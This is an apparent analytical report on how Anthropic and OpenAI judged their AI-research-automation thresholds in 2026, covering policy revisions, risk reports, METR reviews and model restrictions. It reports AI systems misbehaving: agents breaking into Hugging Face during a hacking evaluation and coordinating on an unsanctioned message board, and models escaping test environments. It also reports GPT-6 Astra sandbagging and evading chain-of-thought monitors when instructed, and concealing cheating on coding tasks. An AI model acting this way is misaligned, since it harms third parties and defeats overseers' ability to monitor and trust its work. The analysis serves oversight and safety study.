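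To check whether training might reward a model for seeking power, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 its full training code and had it rate every reinforcement learning environment for this risk from 0 to 100. Apart from a few environments where the grading failed, none scored above 18. Anthropic had also tried to create misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a model with consistent or well-hidden bad goals.

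The first part of the argument relies heavily on the previous model. Many people had used Opus 4.5 for important work, and Anthropic had seen no warning signs. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability, so Anthropic argued that it was probably safe too. Anthropic added that this reasoning would not cover all its future models, because it works only when the new model is not dramatically more capable than one with a good record. That limit is awkward for a safety case about automated research, because if AI makes research faster, successive models may differ more from each other. The previous model's record would then be weaker evidence of safety as the risk grows.

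METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the report and then a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision.

### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Two weeks after ruling on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the new research threshold at the point where Anthropic determines that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic therefore did not have to decide whether its next frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had crossed AI R&D-4, which it was finding hard to rule out. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of that model's system card, Anthropic now put less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

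The change to Anthropic's promises about pausing was larger. Anthropic says its old policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 ended that commitment and moved the strictest protections into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what every leading developer does, so one company's restraint achieves little unless the others join in. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

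What remains of the promise is in an appendix on competitors. "Highly capable" there means past the research-automation threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
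| It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These situations do not include the most likely one, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one has protections that are weak or that outsiders cannot judge. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether a situation applies.

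The old promise was more conditional than Anthropic's summary suggests, because version 2.2 already allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But by default, Anthropic had to stop when its protections fell short, unless a rival's conduct excused it. Now it promises to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. This means that when nobody knows enough about the other companies, Anthropic can choose whether to pause, where the old rule required it to.

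A critic can fairly say that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause just as it was about to matter. For two and a half years the company got credit for a commitment that had constrained it very little, then withdrew it when it could barely rule out that its models had reached the threshold. The collective action problem was not new in 2026, since Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. Its argument also assumes that its being at the frontier of AI development makes the world safer, which is convenient for a leading company to believe and very hard for anyone to check.

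Defenders reasonably answer that a promise a company would break under pressure is worse than none, because governments and the public may rely on it. Anthropic is franker in the new policy about what it will do alone, and the policy adds some accountability. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge significant risks from its models even if its rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

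Both readings imply that, after February 2026, whether Anthropic paused near this threshold would depend mostly on its own judgement, because its rules would seldom require a pause. In April Anthropic added a reminder that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the current policy says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. That wording expresses a willingness to pause but doesn't commit Anthropic to doing so.

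### Revising the threshold in April and July

Anthropic revised its definition of the research threshold twice in the five months after version 3.0. In version 3.1, in April, it specified that the doubling of progress referred to overall capabilities, after readers noted the ambiguity. It told the public that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but wrote in the change log that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to reflect its underlying intent.

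Version 3.4, in July, covered the case where AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would be without them, but discoveries are also getting harder, so the overall pace stays level or falls. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend may continue if the two effects keep cancelling out. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing speed. Anthropic admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

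Each clarification makes sense if runaway acceleration is the only concern, but each also excludes a case that a reader could previously have counted as crossing the threshold. The comparison period also changed, from the years 2018 to 2024 in version 3.0 to the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI in version 3.4. Suppose that progress averaged one unit a year up to 2024 and then ran at 1.5 units a year for reasons unrelated to AI. The February definition would require two units a year, and the July definition would require three. This example is plausible, because Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up it saw in 2025.

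But some revisions made the threshold easier to reach. By July, Anthropic could also declare it met if a model could replace its entire research staff. It could do the same if it expected progress to double but had not yet seen this happen, a provision that mattered within months.

The July revision took effect one week before 15 July, the cutoff date for the August Risk Report's assessment of Anthropic's models. In 2025 the company had similarly narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Opus 4. No public evidence shows that Anthropic changed the research threshold to avoid crossing it, and the rule about level trends probably did not decide the outcome, since the company's own figures showed progress speeding up. Still, the decision is harder to trust when the company keeps editing the definition while deciding whether its models meet it.

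### METR's review of the February Risk Report

Anthropic devoted about 45 pages of its February Risk Report to sabotage and about five to automated research. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. As protections, it said it would keep monitoring the models' research abilities and testing the models for dangerous goals.

METR found the short section unconvincing. Besides criticizing the staff survey, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would "likely disagree" if it had only this evidence. It accepted the conclusion anyway because, after the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research on its own in any key field, and nobody had publicly reported that it had.

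Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but it had not shown this when it released the model. Later evidence cannot justify the release. It is also especially weak protection against a danger that begins inside the company, because Anthropic was already using Opus 4.6, like other leading Claude models, before the public could buy it.

The outside review also lagged behind Anthropic's models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the stronger Mythos Preview, which Anthropic later offered to a limited group.

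METR had recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and better early indicators of progress. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people across the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The essay also reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

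A fourfold gain in output, if real, would have been a large step towards the roughly tenfold increase in labour that Cotra estimates is needed to double the pace of progress. But earlier METR research found that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and a bigger sample does not correct that.

### The August Risk Report

By the time of its second Risk Report, on 14 August, Anthropic had two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2, that were more capable than Mythos 5, its best public model. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) says that Model 2 was the stronger of the two and that staff used it heavily to write software and automate engineering work. Anthropic considered Model 2 a noticeable improvement, but a smaller one than Mythos Preview had been.

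Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 and was not broadly slowing its development. Keeping Model 2 in-house did not remove the main hazard, because the model was already doing the kind of AI research work that the threshold covers.

Anthropic found that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Benzinga, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, but the score it reported on CoBench was 62.8%, against a bar of 85%. That wide gap supports the view that the models could not yet take over researchers' whole job. It is weak evidence of how much they sped up research, since a model that falls well short of replacing researchers can still help them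 a great deal.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the unredacted report than in the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the unredacted text that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read both versions and calculated the factor of 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right because, although both descriptions are accurate, the public version made Anthropic seem further from its threshold than the company itself believed.

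Anthropic now rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February, and was less confident in that rating. It made the same change to its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In June it had disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

The safety case had also become more complicated, relying on eight main claims about sabotage in August, up from four in February. One of the eight concerns serious, undetected misalignment that affects everything a model does. Anthropic thought such misalignment was very unlikely to exist, but claimed only that its precautions were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it did. That is a modest claim about a model in heavy use, and Anthropic deserves credit for stating it plainly.

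Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) rates the research risk as low because the model was well below the level of the company's human researchers and sped up the company's work in line with existing trends. Tests by METR were consistent with this. However, matching the trend is less reassuring when the trend itself may be approaching a doubling.

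### November 2026

Anthropic's position changed across three versions of the documents for its planned initial public offering, which Zinner compared. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

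METR had published its independent assessment on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with confidential research, staff interviews and data on unreleased models. 凤凰网's *研究称Anthropic模型改进速度接近翻倍，AI加速自身发展* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.5 or 2.5. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the most critical stages of training without human help.

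Unreleased models were an important part of this evidence. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is untenable once the internal models are included. If the public sees only released models, it will therefore learn about an acceleration late.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards for general use. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. It also wrote that it did not consider the model to have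 met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", but a day later it told investors that the threshold was met.

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | Risk of sabotage very low but not fully negligible |
| 10 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Below AI R&D-4, which was increasingly hard to rule out |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Risk from automated research very low |
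| 14 August 2026 | Its models as of 15 July, including Model 2 | Research faster, but not by a factor of 2; risk low |
| 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Well below human researchers; risk low |
| 9 November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Threshold not met, but uncertain |
| 10 November 2026 | Its overall progress and expected future models | Threshold met |

The last two rows are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026) used a section heading in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* to accuse Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about automated research. The charge is harsh, but customers who read only the system card got a much calmer picture than investors did. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much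 acceleration it expected, or when.

The determination had few automatic consequences. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its promises to delay probably did not apply, because OpenAI was also reporting large gains from automated research, and Anthropic would have struggled to show either that it was far ahead or that every close rival was well protected. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had to obtain an outside review, because it had said that its newest released model was not past the threshold.

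Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November.

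### The contrast with May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its biological threshold, and it activated the protections. From February to October 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its research-automation threshold. It responded by concluding that they had not, writing extra reports and revising the threshold's definition.

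Anthropic faced large uncertainty in both cases and resolved it in opposite directions. Opus 4's uplift score of 2.53 was about 90% of the acceptable limit of 2.8, and Anthropic judged this too close to rule out that the model had crossed the biological-risk threshold. METR's figure of 1.97, calculated from Anthropic's report, is more than 98% of the doubling that the research threshold requires, yet in August Anthropic still treated that threshold as not crossed. The two figures are different kinds of evidence. The uplift limit was a cutoff for one imperfect trial, while a doubling is part of the research threshold's definition, and 1.97 came from one indicator among several.

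Version 3.0 of the policy explains much of this, because it dropped the old default for doubtful cases. It explains August better than February, when the old default was still in force. The change was still not accidental, since Anthropic wrote both versions.

Anthropic has a strong defense. Treating Opus 4.6 as past AI R&D-4 would have required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case about misalignment. The model already had the security protections, and Anthropic wrote its sabotage report to the standard of the affirmative case. METR also reviewed the report. So in February 2026 Anthropic did much of what it had done in May 2025, when it applied a threshold's requirements while doubting that the model had reached that threshold. It also started early on the plans for its new threshold. By April it had launched the ambitious security research projects, and on 6 October it completed its automated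 jailbreak testing, nearly three months ahead of its target.

This reply works well for AI R&D-4 but less well for what followed. A sabotage report can show that a risk is low but does not lower it, whereas the classifiers of 2025 blocked dangerous answers once they were switched on. The voluntary reports were also possible because AI R&D-4 required so little. Writing them did not require Anthropic to slow its research or stop using its best model. The Risk Report's separate case on automated research was the one that METR found inadequate.

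The November determination is closer to the caution of 2025. Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had observed the doubling, although the timing was awkward for a company courting investors and it could still have cited its uncertainty as a reason to wait. Part of the motive may have been legal, because a company that sells shares has to be careful about leaving out known risks. The forecast gave Anthropic a reason to act before the lagging evidence was conclusive, but the policy let it choose what to do.

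## What OpenAI did under its AI self-improvement category

OpenAI has rated one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High in AI self-improvement. It published the rating and released the model on the same day, 17 November 2026, a week after Anthropic told investors that its own research-automation threshold had been met. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Sol, launched alongside Astra, below High.

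OpenAI had ruled its earlier leading models below High in this category, while giving the same models the High label in biology.

| Released | Model | AI self-improvement | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Below High | High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Below High | High, as a precaution |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | No plausible chance of High | High |
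| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Below High | High, as a precaution |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Below High | High |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | High |

OpenAI changed the wording of its rulings before it changed the rating. In March, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) stated that neither that model nor its predecessors had a "plausible chance" of reaching High. Six months later, OpenAI wrote only that GPT-6 Astra did not reach the threshold. That could be true of a model just under the threshold, whereas the March statement implies a comfortable distance. The rating changed to High a little over eight months after the March statement.

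### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra on five tests it had introduced with GPT-5.6. It had replaced older tests partly because models were scoring too high on one, and partly because another contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

The most informative of the five evaluations uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In six of the tasks, the model has to find misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for. OpenAI expects debugging to show early signs of research ability because it often requires searching through a lot of material but not building anything new. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41 bugs), clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score OpenAI had chosen to indicate High capability. Astra missed only nine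 bugs, so it cannot have been very far below that score.

The other four tests cover:

- writing kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware;
- making a small language model train faster on a single chip;
- turning a raw open-source model into a more useful one within five hours;
- solving 72 machine-learning competition problems.

OpenAI reported strong results on the kernels and an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in training a small model. The small-model test is scored by the share of the original training time that a solution saves, and the best human solution saves 72.38%. In the five-hour test, a model scores 0 if it doesn't improve the open-source model and 1 if its result matches the version the makers trained to follow instructions. An AI judge gives 0 to any attempt that cheats, for example by training on the test's answers.

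OpenAI cautioned that success with a small model doesn't show that Astra could design and run the largest training runs. That is true, but a model can reach High without that ability. OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps its researchers, and none of the five tests measures that directly. A model might fail a five-hour project on its own and still greatly help a researcher who checks its work every hour.

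OpenAI also handled doubt differently in the two categories. In biology, it kept the High label for Astra as a precaution, despite mixed results. In self-improvement, it concluded that Astra was below High, although it warned that all its tests show only the minimum a model can do.

### What the High rating required

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work, so it makes sense that only Astra reached High. But the rating probably changed little about how OpenAI handled Astra.

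At the High level, the framework lists only security controls for self-improvement. OpenAI had gone further in the summer because GPT-6 Astra was rated Critical in cybersecurity. It encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all the model's tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. Both GPT-6.2 models are also rated Critical in cybersecurity, so OpenAI needed strong internal protections for them whatever it decided about self-improvement.

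This resembles OpenAI's decision to apply the High label to GPT-5 in biology, three weeks after it launched the same safeguards for ChatGPT agent. In both cases, the company accepted a more serious label once the protections were in place. That is better than avoiding the label, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if a rating forced it to delay or stop using a model.

The rating came with some analysis specific to research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the tests for High self-improvement and on internal deployment. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviews another part of the card, in which OpenAI models the threats from self-improvement. Version 2 of the framework does not require safeguards designed for automated research at High, but a threat model is a sensible first step towards them.

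### The automated research intern

Three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra and rating it below High, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Chief executive Sam Altman had said in October 2025 that he expected to have one by September 2026, The Information reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Latent Space reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said at Astra's launch that the model was finally the intern he had wanted.

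OpenAI's next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), such a system would choose its own research questions and need less supervision to test them. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

OpenAI published data on how its research staff used coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with some independence. The median researcher used them only modestly in January, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day.

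OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The Rundown AI points out that the ratio measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea still adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI also counts some people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers, so the figure is not a ratio of AI scientists to human scientists.

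Other data are better evidence of what the agents achieved. Staff posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI did not think the requests had moved to another channel run by people. One team stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had fallen. Experiments per experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

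The agents mostly wrote research code, gave technical help and monitored runs. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. They succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several lengths, but they still needed a lot of steering. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI excluded cases where it could not tell whether an agent had succeeded, and such cases are probably common in research.

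### Had OpenAI already reached High in September?

OpenAI's High level is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineering assistant, and the September data are some evidence that its models had already reached that level.

The median researcher was using agents every day, so the gains were not limited to a few enthusiasts. The agents' need for steering is only weak evidence against them, since a human assistant also needs direction. Over 250 working days, $600 a day of computing comes to $150,000, about what an engineer might earn in a year. OpenAI has not disclosed its internal cost, which may be much less, but it was willing to use a great deal of scarce computing power on these assistants. Astra had fixed 32 bugs of the kind that take experienced researchers hours or days, and a good mid-career engineer new to those experiments might not have done better.

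One argument in the case against is that OpenAI chose the word "intern". An intern can do a well-defined task, but a mid-career engineer is also expected to work out what the task should be and notice when it is the wrong one. The frequent interventions suggest that the agents were weaker at this. The framework also refers to every researcher, and half of OpenAI's researchers used agents less than the median. Most importantly, heavy use does not necessarily mean a large effect. OpenAI itself warned that research can slow down at the steps that are hardest to automate, so overall progress would probably not keep up with these figures.

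The public evidence does not establish that OpenAI had reached High in AI self-improvement in September, but it is hard to rule out. OpenAI was in much the same position on biology in July 2025, and it applied the High label then. It had no rule like Anthropic's old default for doubtful cases, and for self-improvement it relied on tests whose results were below the thresholds it had set.

OpenAI also used different evidence for the two announcements. It cited data on how its staff worked when it declared that it had met a goal it was proud of, but relied on test scores to decide that it had not reached the High threshold, which carried obligations. The staff data were more relevant to that threshold, because OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on its researchers.

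### Pachocki's warning

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on the same day as the research data, argues that AI will likely drive more and more of its own development within a few years. Pachocki attributes most progress to greater computing power and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. He strongly expects, based on internal results, that the current pace will continue into recursive self-improvement. OpenAI concentrates its research on recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He writes that OpenAI could, for example, make its models better at mathematical research, but gives that a lower priority.

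His main worry is that nobody can be sure how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. He distinguishes goal alignment (trying to do the assigned task) from value alignment (acting on good principles even when instructions are unclear or conflict). Value alignment matters more in the long run, because a model doing research will meet many situations its trainers did not foresee.

Pachocki describes two main ways of training for alignment, both with serious weaknesses. One is to reward good behaviour while the model learns to complete tasks. This works well on average, but it depends on how many situations the training covers. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into computer systems but followed a rule against manipulating people. The other is to build on good patterns in the text the model first learns from. These patterns can weaken when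 developers later train the model hard on difficult goals, and it may learn to reinterpret its good principles to justify whatever achieves the goal.

Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI depends on checking the results. It mainly monitors the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But Pachocki says the company can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise. They are also better at controlling what they write, and can do more without writing out their reasoning.

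Tests of GPT-6 Astra support him. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. It also found that Astra followed instructions about what to put in its chain of thought 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

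OpenAI then told Astra to do badly on purpose and to avoid detection. On questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch this behaviour reliably. But when Astra tried to solve difficult maths problems secretly while writing code, a monitor that could see everything Astra wrote and every action it took noticed every time.

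This also matters for the self-improvement rulings, because a low score shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model didn't underperform on purpose. In its framework, OpenAI tells staff to find a testing method that overcomes deliberate underperformance, or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. In biology, OpenAI makes such an estimate by counting refusals as correct answers, but this doesn't correct for poor answers that the model presents as its best.

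Pachocki accepts that defending against other dangerous AI is a strong reason to keep building smarter models quickly, but argues that it must not excuse recklessness. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He wants developers to slow down voluntarily until they have common safety standards, and wants outside bodies to enforce them.

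Pachocki openly says that a rapid acceleration of AI research may be the wrong choice for the field as a whole, yet he helps lead a company that is pursuing it so as not to fall behind. Anthropic made the same kind of argument for dropping its promise to pause. Both companies say they would prefer a slower race but that stopping alone would achieve little. Pachocki says OpenAI will hold off on further scaling unilaterally if necessary, but he doesn't say what conditions would require it.

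When OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models in August, their share of the computing in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that restricting one model may move research elsewhere without slowing it.

### Relying on models for safety research

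Pachocki's plan depends on using an automated researcher to help solve alignment, so it matters whether OpenAI would notice a model doing poor work on purpose. Astra underperformed in the tests because OpenAI told it to, so the tests are not evidence that it does so on its own. But the results suggest that OpenAI could easily miss a model that did.

OpenAI also tested the first layer of its regular monitoring system, which is meant to miss less than the second. On the programming tasks, this layer caught 2.1% of the deliberate failures when Astra was told to evade detection and under half when Astra was not. On the questions about dangerous knowledge, it caught almost none, whatever Astra's instructions were.

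In another test, Astra could make its cheating on impossible coding tasks harder to spot when asked. OpenAI took this as a sign that a misaligned model might mislead the company about how well its monitors work.

Undetected poor work could seriously mislead a company that relies on such a model. If a hundred agents work on capabilities and a hundred on safety, and only the safety agents hold back, the safety team will get less done and may wrongly conclude that its problems are harder. The company could then spend months on a method that doesn't work, or give up on one that does. If the agents refused openly, the staff would at least know to do the task themselves.

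OpenAI's more reassuring evidence about Astra doesn't rule this out. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence about actions that monitors can recognise, such as deleting files without permission, but much weaker evidence about quiet underperformance, because a monitor that misses it produces no warning.

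Pachocki's plan could still work, but developers would need to compare how hard a model works on different kinds of research, and have people redo a sample of the safety work, before they could rely on the model's results. These checks take researchers' time, which automation is supposed to save.

### If a rival goes ahead without safeguards

OpenAI's safeguards near its research thresholds could also depend on what rivals do. The "marginal risk" clause in its framework lets OpenAI relax them if it rigorously confirms that a rival has gone ahead without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI remains more protective than the rival.

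This clause has little to relax at the High threshold for self-improvement, because the framework requires only security measures there. It matters much more at the Critical threshold. OpenAI lists the duty to halt development under the heading of safeguard guidelines, so it could argue that the clause lets it adjust the halt too. If a rival kept building a model at the Critical threshold without precautions, OpenAI might continue too and claim to be more protective because it monitored its own model more closely.

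It would be hard to confirm what a rival had done, though. A dangerous biological model usually has to reach the public, where outsiders can test it, before it does much harm. A company can automate its research without releasing anything, and even METR, with confidential access to Anthropic, could not say for certain how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. The requirement of rigorous confirmation would seldom be met if applied strictly, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met.

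In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. The GPT-6 Astra system card, published weeks later, still used version 2's definition of Critical cybersecurity almost word for word, so the clause on rivals was probably still in force. OpenAI justified Astra's release by arguing that its own safeguards were sufficient. It did not rely on a rival's conduct.

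## Cases in 2026 where a developer restricted or delayed a model

Anthropic and OpenAI held models back three times in 2026, which neither had needed to do for its 2025 releases. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In the summer, OpenAI stopped part of its training and delayed Astra. In November, Anthropic put off training its next model and held back some launches. Hacking was the main worry in the first two cases. The third came almost three weeks after Anthropic told investors that it had met its research-automation threshold, so it is the closest of the three to a decision about AI that automates AI research.

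### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the day the company published version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix those flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic gave access to a group of launch partners and about 40 other organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing.

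The restriction applied only to customers. Anthropic's own staff had been using the model for six weeks when the company announced it, and they kept using it afterward. Such a restriction can keep a hacking tool away from criminals, but it does almost nothing to stop a model from speeding up research inside the company.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later defended Anthropic's record by saying the company had held Mythos back for four months. The delay cost Anthropic general sales of its best model during those months, though it kept using the model for its own work.

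No written rule required the restriction. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had thresholds for known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic limited the product because of that danger anyway, which is better evidence of caution than following a rule would have been.

Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its risk analysis, either when it deployed the model publicly or within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its analysis on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began and some weeks after the launch partners got access. This would have been late if giving the partners access counted as public deployment, or if Anthropic had made its determination more than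 30 days earlier. The policy set no deadline for the determination, so the company could decide when the 30 days started.

The credential that a few contractors had obtained also made the restriction incomplete for about two weeks. Anthropic kept its later Model 2 in-house too, but told Axios that it was one of many exploratory models the company trains without intending to release them.

### The July incidents

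OpenAI's slowdown began after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill, at the time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

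Other companies had similar incidents that summer. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Meta among the developers whose models had escaped from internal test environments. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Meta blamed an outside testing company for its incident. The tester had misconfigured a system, which let a Meta model still in development reach the internet and hack a third party.

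At the time of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's public products had stronger safeguards than some of its research runs. OpenAI later tested those product safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. It had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training and on its staff's use of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. This is an uncomfortable precedent for a developer near a research-automation threshold, because the weaker protection was in the developer's own research.

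### What OpenAI stopped

| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stopped them immediately after the attack | Limited code execution fairly quickly, the rest case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped it | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Put it on hold | 28 August |
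| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Paused it from 7 August | As each piece of work met the requirements |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |

The first two stops were a response to the attack. Astra was not involved in the attack, but a few days of test results in early August gave OpenAI a separate reason for concern. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and said so publicly the next day.

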